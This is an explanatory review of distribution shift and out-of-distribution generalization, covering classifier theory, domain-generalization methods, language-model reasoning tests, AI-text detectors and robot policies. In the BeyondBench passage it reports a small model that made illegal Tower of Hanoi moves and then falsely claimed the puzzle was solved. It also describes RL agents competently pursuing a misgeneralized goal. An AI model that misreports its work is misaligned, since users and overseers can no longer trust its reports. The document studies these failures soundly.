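The middle term, ½ d(S, T), measures how much the two domains differ for the kind of classifier in use. Any two rules the learner could have chosen may disagree at different rates in S and T, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest such difference for any pair of rules. In practice, developers can estimate it without labels by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The distance is close to zero if this classifier does no better than chance, but if it separates the inputs perfectly, ½ d(S, T) is 1 and the bound no longer limits the error in T.

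The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule available to the learner can achieve.

Suppose the learner in the cow example must choose between two rules, one that follows the background and one that follows shape. The rules disagree on 14% of the training photographs and 74% of those in the new region, so ½ d(S, T) = 0.74 − 0.14 = 0.60. The shape rule has the lowest combined error, 0.10 in each place, so λ = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The background rule has a training error of 0.05, so the bound on its error in the new region is 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.85. Its actual error there is 0.80.

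The bound for the shape rule is 0.90, although the rule's actual error is 0.10. The bound is correct for both rules, but a developer who chose the rule with the lower bound would choose the background rule. The distance and λ are the same for every rule, so the bounds differ only in the source error, and the learner was misled by relying on that same error.

A developer with no labels from the new place also cannot calculate λ. If cats and dogs swapped names, as in the earlier example, the distance would be zero but λ would be 1. Any rule would be wrong on the same share of pictures that it used to get right, so its errors in the old and new places would add up to 1.

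Developers must therefore assume that a single rule works well in both domains for the bound to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their result is relative to the best joint rule, and that an absolute guarantee would need a specific assumption about how the domains are related.

### The proposed cures

Each of the usual remedies supplies an assumption of this kind, and works when the assumption is true.

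**Reweighting** makes the training data resemble the new region. With the usual weights for covariate shift, Q(x)/P(x), every photograph with conflicting cues in the cow example would count 74/14, or about 5.3, times. This doesn't help, because the background is still right in 68% of those photographs. The weights correct only for covariate shift, but the classifier faces a concept shift. A cow-shaped animal on sand is a cow 32% of the time in the training data and 97% in the new region.

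Weights that also take the label into account do work. Developers can count each photograph with a misleading background 16 times (0.80/0.05) and each of the others 0.21 times (0.20/0.95). The weighted data then match the new region, and shape becomes the better cue. But someone has to mark the backgrounds and know that the background is right 20% of the time in the new region. The misleading photographs, 5% of the data, also end up with 80% of the weight, so 1,000 photographs carry about as much information as 78 equally weighted ones. Developers who don't know the 20% figure can weight the data so that the background is right half the time, which makes it useless as a cue. Equalizing disease rates between hospitals relies on the same idea.

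**Invariant risk minimization** (IRM) needs training data from several places. It searches for features on which the same simple classifier performs best in every place. Suppose the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in one training region and 87% in another, while shape does so 90% of the time in both. The background averages 91%, so ordinary training still favors it over shape. A method that searches for stable relationships should reject the background and keep shape, because the background's relationship to the label changes between regions. If the background had been right 95% of the time in both regions, the method would have had no basis for rejecting it.

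**Worst-group training**, or group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), gives extra weight to whichever group of examples has the highest error. With the same two regions as groups, the background rule scores 87% in its worse region and the shape rule scores 90%, so training favors shape. If the background had been right 92% of the time in the second region, training would have favored the background rule instead. Finer groups are safer because the background rule scores zero on a group made up only of photographs with misleading backgrounds.

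Another difficulty is that large networks can fit every training photograph perfectly, which leaves no worst group to improve. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the method as dependent on heavy regularization, which strongly limits how closely the model may fit its training data.

More varied training data can change which rule a model learns. If a fraction p of the training photographs came from the new region, the background would indicate the right answer 95 − 75p percent of the time. That falls below 90% once p exceeds one-fifteenth, so 7% of the photographs would be enough. CLIP's robustness also came mainly from the make-up of its data.

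More data alone does not remove shortcuts, and Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large datasets usually contain many of them. Changing the variety of the data does not always help either. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict how physical systems such as waves and fluids develop. They kept the training set the same size but changed its mix of simple and complex cases. Including more complex cases lowered the error under familiar conditions but raised the ratio of error under changed conditions to error under familiar ones. Part of that increase may simply reflect the lower familiar error, because the ratio rises whenever familiar error falls faster than error under changed conditions. Still, errors in the worst conditions were seven to eight times the familiar level, so a large gap remained despite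 the added complexity.

### Ordinary training catches up

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for training on several domains and testing on a new one, each evaluated with its own datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for comparing them fairly. It had seven image datasets, including the camera-trap photographs from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. In each run, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain, such as drawings or one camera location, and trained on the rest. They compared eight of the methods with ordinary training, using the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts for each, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

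Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the held-out domains. The best special method averaged 67.2%, while IRM averaged 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. Most of their shortfall came from one dataset. On the camera-trap images, all nine methods scored between 46.1% and 49.3%.

Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which means randomly cropping, flipping or recoloring the training images. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, so if the alterations happen to destroy a shortcut, the model cannot use it.

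Part of the problem is how methods are tuned. Developers usually choose the settings that score best on held-out images from the training domains. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color is a shortcut, IRM tuned this way scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using images from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%. IRM could learn a better rule, but the color shortcut also worked on the held-out training images, so choosing settings on those images favored ones that relied on it. They argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to tune it, because developers who have no data from the test domain cannot use it to choose settings.

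The comparison is only limited evidence against the special methods, because most of the datasets do not contain the problem that IRM was designed to solve. Dimitriadis and colleagues borrow a distinction from another benchmark. In a *diversity shift*, the test inputs come from a region that the training data missed, while in a *correlation shift*, a misleading cue weakens or reverses. Colored MNIST is a clear correlation shift, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves point out that in the other six datasets the domain probably reveals nothing about the correct label. They also doubt that some of the tests are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few.

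Most of the special methods add a penalty to the training error and minimize the two together. A later paper, *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023), proposes that this raises the ordinary training error so much that it hurts performance everywhere. Its remedy is to minimize the penalty only among models whose training error is already as low as training can make it. This suits underspecification, where many models have the same training error and the penalty can be used to select one, but it doesn't suit the cow example, where the shape rule would be excluded because it makes twice as many training errors as the background rule.

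### Foundation models for tables

Much of the data that banks, hospitals and governments use comes in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. Since the early 2020s, researchers have built foundation models for such data. These models learn from huge numbers of tables and can then make predictions about a new table, given its labeled rows as context, with no further training.

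*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine such models on three tasks. The models had to predict whether borrowers would repay a home loan, with a different mix of outcomes in the test data; which children had high lead levels in their blood, with a change in household poverty; and who would vote, with the American South held out of the training data. The scores are AUC values, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

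The drop in score from familiar to shifted data ranged from 0.003 for voting to 0.060 for lead levels, and depended more on the task than on the model. Models that did better on familiar data generally did better on shifted data too, as with the ImageNet classifiers. Models trained on real tables fitted the data better than those trained only on artificial ones and scored somewhat higher under shift. They were no more robust, though, since their drops averaged about 0.019, against 0.012 for the others.

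The comparison of training data is rough. Loza and colleagues group TabFM with the models trained on real tables, but describe its training data as artificial. Two models also have no results on voting, the task with the highest scores, which distorts the group averages. Loza and colleagues also write in their summary that every model got worse under shift, but their breakdown includes a few that improved slightly.

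A change in the share of people who repay cannot by itself explain the drop in AUC on the loan task, because AUC depends on how a model ranks repayers against defaulters, not on how many there are of each. The drop must come from some other difference between the groups, or from chance. The familiar test set had only 278 rows, few enough for an AUC to be off by 0.03 through luck alone.

A model can lose less accuracy on new data if it has a suitable assumption built in. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared LightGBM, a leading method based on decision trees, with a model that adds up smooth curves, each for a single column or a pair of columns. In each of 40 datasets, a search procedure removed a region of the inputs, and the models trained on the rest and predicted the missing part. The smooth model's accuracy dropped less than LightGBM's, by a statistically significant margin. This was a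 diversity shift, in which the underlying relationship holds, so a smooth curve can reasonably extend across the gap. Smoothness would not help if a cue's relationship to the outcome reversed.

### What it would take to cope with every shift

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must have learned if it already copes with a very large set of shifts.

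Their answer is a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which, with probabilities for each link. Unlike a table of correlations, it predicts what happens when someone intervenes. In the cow example, an animal's species determines its shape but is linked to the background only through where farmers keep their herds. Moving a cow to a beach changes the background but not the shape, a fact that the training statistics alone do not contain.

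The theorem concerns *local interventions*, which change one variable in a way that does not depend on the others, such as moving an object in a picture or swapping grass for sand. Suppose an agent makes the best possible decision after every such intervention and every random mixture of them. Then, for almost all decision problems, an observer who sees only its decisions can reconstruct the causal diagram, with all its probabilities, for every variable that affects the agent's success. If the agent falls short of the best result by a small amount δ, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for all these changes.

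The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose someone swaps grass and sand in a fraction p of the cow and camel photographs and tells the agent what p is. The background is then right 95 − 90p percent of the time. Shape is right 90% of the time, so the best agent follows the background until its accuracy also falls to 90%, at p = 1/18, and then switches to shape. An observer who knows how accurate shape is can calculate from the switching point that the background was originally right 95% of the time. With enough different mixtures, Richens and Everitt can recover every link this way.

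The result rests on two main assumptions. First, at least some shifts must change the best decision, since otherwise the agent could ignore them all. Second, the agent's decision must not affect the surroundings on which its success depends, which is true of a classifier labeling a photograph but not of a robot moving objects. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove the second assumption.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because coping with unannounced shifts is at least as hard and so requires at least as much knowledge.

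The theorem applies to fewer practical cases than the paper's title may suggest. It requires an agent that can handle interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and no existing system has shown anything close to that. Robustness to fewer shifts implies only a partial causal model. For example, a classifier that copes with new backgrounds need not contain any information about why cows live where they do. "Learned" here means that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. The theorem does not show that the network stores one in any recognizable form.

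The theorem also does not provide a way to acquire such a model. Data from a single set of conditions can show that two variables are associated, but generally not which influences the other. To learn that, a learner needs interventions, data from changed conditions or further assumptions. This is another form of the gap in the Ben-David bound, since ordinary training data do not contain the information that would make transfer safe.

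A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), considers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Whether such an agent must have a *world model*, an internal model that predicts how the surroundings will respond to its actions, depends on how far ahead it has to plan. An agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of each action can behave perfectly without one.

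## Can language models interpret problems unlike those they were trained on?

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. Developers then train it further on example instructions and responses, and often on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training is so broad that it is hard to say which problems are out of distribution, especially as companies rarely disclose the text they use to train their leading models.

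Even results on a new exam can be hard to interpret. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared scores on two editions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. People did better on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, possibly because the 2024 questions were already in their training data.

A problem can also be familiar from one stage of training and new to another. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a programming request in an unusual format. The web text the model first learned from may have covered the programming thoroughly, while its later training on instructions contained nothing in that format. If the model fails, it is because it has trouble following the instruction, so more facts about programming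 would not help.

Problems based on a sum such as 45 + 36 can be new in at least four ways. A story about 45 apples and 36 pears changes only the wording. A question about this morning's price of apples requires a new fact. Doing the sum in base 9, where the highest digit is 8, changes the rules, so the answer is 82 instead of 81. Asking a model to add the numbers, reverse the digits of the result, and then find the remainder after dividing by seven may combine familiar steps in a way no training text did.

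Rewording a problem is a covariate shift. Changing its rule, for example by putting a sum in base 9, is a concept shift, because the right answer to the same sum changes. A language model's instructions can state the new rule, whereas nothing in the cow classifier's input indicated that the background had stopped being reliable. If the model has learned addition in a general form, it should be able to adapt at once.

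Missing facts are a separate problem because a model cannot work out this morning's price by reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that questions like this require a search or another outside source rather than a better-adjusted model. The main tests of the past few years have therefore focused on wording, rules and combinations.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed one of the usual assumptions in each. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The table shows some of GPT-4's scores when the prompt asked it to reason step by step (chain of thought).

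| Task | Changed rule | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out a program's result | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | North and south swap | 98.0% | 71.0% |
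| Checking a logical conclusion | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 kept almost none of its skill there. It kept most of it in logic.

To check whether GPT-4 failed because it didn't understand the new rule, Wu and colleagues added a much easier question to each task, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly, so it usually knew how base 9 works but still failed to add in it.

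Results in other bases count against another possible explanation, that the changed tasks are inherently harder. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but 38.4% in base 11 and 23.4% in base 9. It did better in base 16 than in base 9 even though base 16 is further from ordinary arithmetic and needs six extra digits. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both probably appear far more often in the training text than bases 9 and 11.

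With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 88.4% of sums right in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10, which suggests that it had not only memorized sums. Models that were better at the usual version of a task also tended to be better at the changed one. Wu and colleagues concluded that models use both general reasoning and recall of familiar cases. They did not test people, who might also make mistakes in base 9, though they expected that people could get it right with enough time. The rules they chose were uncommon but not new, so the drop could be larger for entirely new rules.

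### School mathematics with the details changed

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues made smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but not the reasoning needed. They also wrote harder versions with two extra clauses, such as a discount on large bills, and versions with an irrelevant remark.

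In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The team tested 25 models, including the three below.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
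|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range of scores on the new versions, as would be expected if some originals had leaked into the training data. However, the evidence for this first drop is weak. With only 100 original questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and Phi-3-mini's score fell by 4.3. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the original score as exact. They concede in an appendix that their results would not be significant under a test that allows for chance in both scores.

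That objection matters much less for the irrelevant remarks, which lowered even o1-preview's score by about 15 points compared with the ordinary new versions. Some models did no better when they first saw eight solved versions of the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that language models could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. But the result could also mean that the models had learned to use every number, which usually works in the training data because school problems rarely include a number that the solution does not use. A model could reason well about the quantities and still be wrong about which ones matter.

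Two extra clauses more than halved Phi-3-mini's score but barely affected o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before it answers. Because this weakness varies so much between models released within the same year, it is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

By 2025 such reasoning models were common, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested them on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was a river crossing for pairs of actors and agents, in which no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two involved swapping checkers and stacking blocks.

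The team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both solved almost none of the large ones. Near the size where they began to fail, the reasoning models also started to write less, although they had plenty of their allowance of 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) left. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help with either of the two puzzles where the team tried it.

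Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed much of the collapse on the design of the test. The clearest error was that the test counted every attempt at an unsolvable river-crossing puzzle as a failure. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with N pairs and a boat that holds k people is solvable if and only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Apple's larger puzzles used a boat for three, so those with six or more pairs cannot be solved.

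Lawsen also argued, less convincingly, that the models ran into limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks but not the 8,191 needed for 13. But most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine disks, which takes 511 moves. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped before they had to, since one model's output included a statement that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

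When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they did very well, though in only a few trials. This shows that they could produce the method, but because such programs are a standard textbook exercise, the result isn't evidence that they could work out a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

A small, constant error rate could produce the collapse even if the model still understands the method at larger sizes. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes T moves without a mistake with probability pᵀ. At 99.9% accuracy per move, that probability is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. But a constant error rate cannot explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves on 12 disks but after about 100 moves on ten.

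Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed the river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web. As in base 9, the less common problem was harder for the model than its length or logic would suggest.

*BeyondBench* (2025), a later test set with puzzles of this kind, includes a run in which the small model Qwen3-4B, without extended reasoning, made an illegal move at step 23 of a 127-move Tower of Hanoi. The rest of its output contained more illegal moves and ended with a claim that the puzzle was solved.

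### Models with a known training history

None of these tests could establish what the models had seen before. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z, so FISH becomes SVFU. The other moves the first letter to the end, so FISH becomes ISHF. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write out the intermediate step as well as the answer.

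The models scored 100% on combinations of operations from the training data. In a harder test, the training data contained three of the four possible pairs of operations and the test used the fourth. The models scored 0.01%, although only the combination was new. They scored zero when the test included an operation that was absent from training. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and sometimes added or dropped letters to make four.

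The written reasoning could be misleading too. On the missing fourth pair, the models wrote the intermediate steps correctly and then almost always gave the wrong answer. Other models were trained only on "replace, then move" and tested on "move, then replace". They wrote the wrong steps but still got the right answer every time, because both orders give the same result, such as turning FISH into VFUS.

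Zhao and colleagues support their account with a bound much like the Ben-David one. Leaving out sampling error,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ,

where B is the largest possible penalty for one answer and Δ, between 0 and 1, is the distance between the training and test distributions. The bound limits how badly a model can do, but it does not predict that the model will do badly. For any combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1, whether the model has memorized its examples or learned to combine steps freely. If B is also 1, the bound allows an error of 2, which rules nothing out.

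The experiments are stronger evidence than the bound, but they support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Training on only two operations, in three pairings, gives a model little basis for learning that operations can follow one another in any order, whereas text from the web contains countless combinations of procedures. Zhao and colleagues did find similar patterns when they fine-tuned two larger models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their letter problems, but they acknowledge that their setting may not capture the variety of natural language. The models also generally learned a new combination quickly with further training in which about 15 of every 100,000 examples were of the new kind.

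### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

A proof of an open problem cannot be in the training data, so producing one is strong evidence that a system can go beyond that data. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

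In October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms, discussed in Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Researchers had widely believed that n log n was the best possible, according to David Harvey's note on the algorithm (2026). A model that could only repeat the prevailing view in its training text would have had no reason to look for a faster algorithm.

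These results overturn the broadest conclusions of the earlier papers. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that language models only replicate reasoning steps from their training data, and in 2025 Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the approach might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Neither view can explain a proof that had eluded mathematicians for more than 160 years. Even if every step resembled something in the literature, the combination was new. The failure on untrained combinations of letter operations therefore cannot hold for language models in general.

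Proofs of open problems do not refute the narrower finding that models do better on familiar versions of a task. A proof shows that a system succeeded at least once, while a benchmark measures how often it succeeds. Companies announce the open problems their systems solve but seldom list the ones they fail to solve. A system could prove a famous conjecture and still be less accurate at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10. The old scores come from models that companies have since replaced, so they do not show how large that gap is now.

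People also contributed to the result. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model did together, and it doesn't show whether Claude would have found a promising approach without Alpöge.

The other contribution came from computer checking. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but they do not have to trust the model's reasoning or read millions of lines to look for mistakes.

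Checking can also change what an unreliable system can do. Without it, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has less than a 2% chance of completing 4,095 steps without an error. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model tries again, the model will finish after about 4,095/0.999, or roughly 4,099, attempts on average. A model that was right only one time in ten would need about 41,000 attempts, which is slow but possible. Real proofs are harder because a valid step can still lead to a dead end, but the calculation shows why long chains of reasoning are less likely to fail when something outside the model catches the errors.

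Wang and colleagues make the related argument that no practical adjustment to any foundation model will cover every new input, so systems also need outside tools and a way to verify their answers. They admit that part of this is true by definition, since adding a useful tool can only extend what a system can do, but it is harder to determine whether a suitable tool exists.

For many problems, no program can check the answer. None can certify that a summary has kept the important points of a contract, or that advice suits an unusual patient. Developers therefore have no easy, exact signal for training the model, and users have no automatic way to discard bad answers, which may read as smoothly as good ones. Shojaee and colleagues note that their method depends on simulators that can check every move, which may not be feasible in less structured fields. Success in mathematics is therefore good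 evidence that language models can solve new problems, but weaker evidence that they will be reliable on new problems whose answers are hard to check.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a passage is one such problem, because the text alone doesn't prove who wrote it. Trained detectors can do extremely well on their own benchmark and poorly elsewhere. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on several collections of human and machine writing. They measured how much machine text each detector caught when set to wrongly flag 1% of human text.

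A detector trained on academic peer reviews caught 99.9% of the machine-written reviews in its own benchmark. It caught only 3.4% of the machine-written text in MAGE, a collection that covers ten kinds of writing, and 34.0% and 26.2% in two other collections. Both the topics and the models that generated the text differed between benchmarks, so it is unclear from these figures which change lowered the detection rate more.

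Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of writing and tested them on the tenth, keeping the text generators the same to isolate the effect of the kind of writing. The detectors gave 60.4% of the human-written passages at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) similarly reports that detectors trained on academic essays or on questions and answers often miss more machine-written text or raise more false alarms on other material.

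Some detectors did transfer. One trained on MIRAGE detected 89.1% of the machine-written peer reviews, more than the 78.4% it detected on its own benchmark. One trained on MAGE detected an average of 89.6% across five kinds of text from an early collection of ChatGPT answers. But a detector's score on its original benchmark is a poor predictor of whether it will transfer, since the one with the nearly perfect score did worst on MAGE.

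Adding more training collections helped but didn't close the gap. Shen and colleagues also tried a second detector that adapts to each new kind of writing from ten human and ten machine examples. Combining it with the original raised the average detection rate on unfamiliar kinds of writing from 58.8% to 69.0%, again with 1% false alarms. This method requires knowing in advance whether a human or a machine wrote each of the 20 examples.

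## Why is acting in a changing setting harder than recognising one?

A robot's movements affect its next input, so one error can lead to another. Suppose an arm carrying a cup to a shelf drifts a centimeter too far left. Its next camera image shows the arm in a position that never occurred in training, and the policy must choose the next movement from that image. If that movement is slightly wrong too, the following image will be even less like those in training. Misjudging one essay doesn't make a text detector more likely to misjudge the next, because its answers don't affect which essays it receives.

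A robot's policy can cause its own distribution shift. After a few small errors, the policy is working from inputs unlike those it learned from, even if nobody has moved a shelf or the camera. Spam filters also change the data they receive, but over days or weeks, while a robot can drift into unfamiliar positions within a second.

### How small errors compound

Many robot policies learn by imitation. People guide the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the policy until it chooses the same movements. If such a policy has a 1% chance of a slip at each step of a 100-step task, its chance of finishing without a slip is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

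How much the slips cost depends on what happens afterward. If the policy repairs each one at once, an average run loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 step. If the first slip ruins the rest of the run, the expected number of good steps is

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63,

so an average run loses about 37 steps. (It is a coincidence of these particular numbers that 37 appears twice.)

Unrepaired slips do disproportionately more damage in longer tasks. At the same error rate, they ruin about 0.5 steps in a 10-step task and 2.0 in a 20-step task. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because there are twice as many chances to slip and each slip ruins about twice as many steps. With immediate repair, doubling the length only doubles the loss.

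*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general result for how mistakes add up. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert's demonstrations cover, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, then over T steps its total penalty can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with T²ε. Developers who test a policy on held-out demonstrations measure only ε. A policy can therefore match the expert's choices 99% of the time on that test and still go wrong in most of its runs.

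T²ε is an upper limit, not a forecast. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, it equals 100 steps, the entire task, but even the ruinous case above loses only 37. Real policies also recover from some of their mistakes.

Errors seem to compound in LIBERO, a standard set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects around a table. Most of the tasks are short, such as putting a bowl on a plate, but nine of the ten in its "long" group have two parts, such as putting both the soup and the tomato sauce in a basket. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for the vision-language-action model π0, which averages 97.1% on the three other groups and 85.2% on the long one. If a long task were two short ones in a row with independent failures, π0 should succeed about 94% of the time. Compounding could explain why it scores lower than that, although the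 long tasks may also contain harder movements.

Acting is harder partly because skilled people rarely get into difficulty, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovery. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a training method from 2011, collects those examples deliberately. Developers first train a policy on demonstrations, then let it control the robot and record the situations it gets into. The expert labels each situation with the right movement, and the developers add these labelled examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. In the cup example, the expert would label the images of the arm too far left with a movement back to the right.

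If the expert could undo any slip in at most u extra steps, the limit on the policy's total extra steps becomes roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. With u = 3 in the example above, the limit is 3 steps instead of 100. It now grows in proportion to the task's length, not its square.

DAgger has drawbacks. Someone has to let a half-trained robot act, and an expert has to judge its movements without being in control. It also covers only the situations that arise during its training rounds. If someone later moves the camera, the policy may make new mistakes in places where it used to be reliable.

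### Policies that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to them. It practices from wherever its own actions take it, so its training includes chances to recover from mistakes. But it gets this practice only in the settings where it trains.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues measured how many settings an agent must train on to handle new ones. They built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which software generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents that trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. In some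 games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close this gap.

The same generator made both sets of levels, so these tests involved no distribution shift. The problem was a shortage of examples, which is easy to overlook because an agent may process millions of images in training. If those images all come from 100 levels, the agent has seen only 100 layouts and can do well by learning what to do at each point in them. The same applies to a robot that practices a task thousands of times in one kitchen.

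Training on a larger variety of levels helps an agent keep its skill, but the agent can still use that skill to pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then tested them on levels where it was placed randomly. The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over gaps, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

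During training, an agent earned the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to go to the end. This is underspecification again, except that the tied rules are now goals. When an agent pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, researchers call the failure *goal misgeneralization*. In another of the team's games, agents needed keys to open chests and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agents collected far more than they could use.

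A drop in score doesn't show whether an agent has lost its competence or is competently pursuing the wrong goal. The difference matters because a robot that works smoothly toward the wrong goal can do much more harm than one that stops working in a new room. As with the cow and camel classifier, a few training examples that break the pattern can help. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in a small fraction of the training levels, agents ignored it much less often. But developers can't add such examples until they know which two goals coincide in training.

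### Moving the camera or the arm

With robots, testers can study in more detail what makes a policy fail, because they can repeat the same task while changing one thing at a time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this using LIBERO, with seven kinds of change, each made before the task began. All these tests, like the other versions of LIBERO below, took place in simulation.

The ten vision-language-action models had an average success rate of 90.6% on the ordinary tasks. The average fell to 28.5% when the fixed camera had a new position or field of view, and to 30.5% when the arm started in a new pose. The table gives the success rates of two of these models, along with later results from *ΔWAM* (2026) for π0.5, the successor to π0.

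| Change before the task | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Camera view | 15.8% | 59.7% | 75.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 77.5% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 85.6% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 96.9% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.6% |
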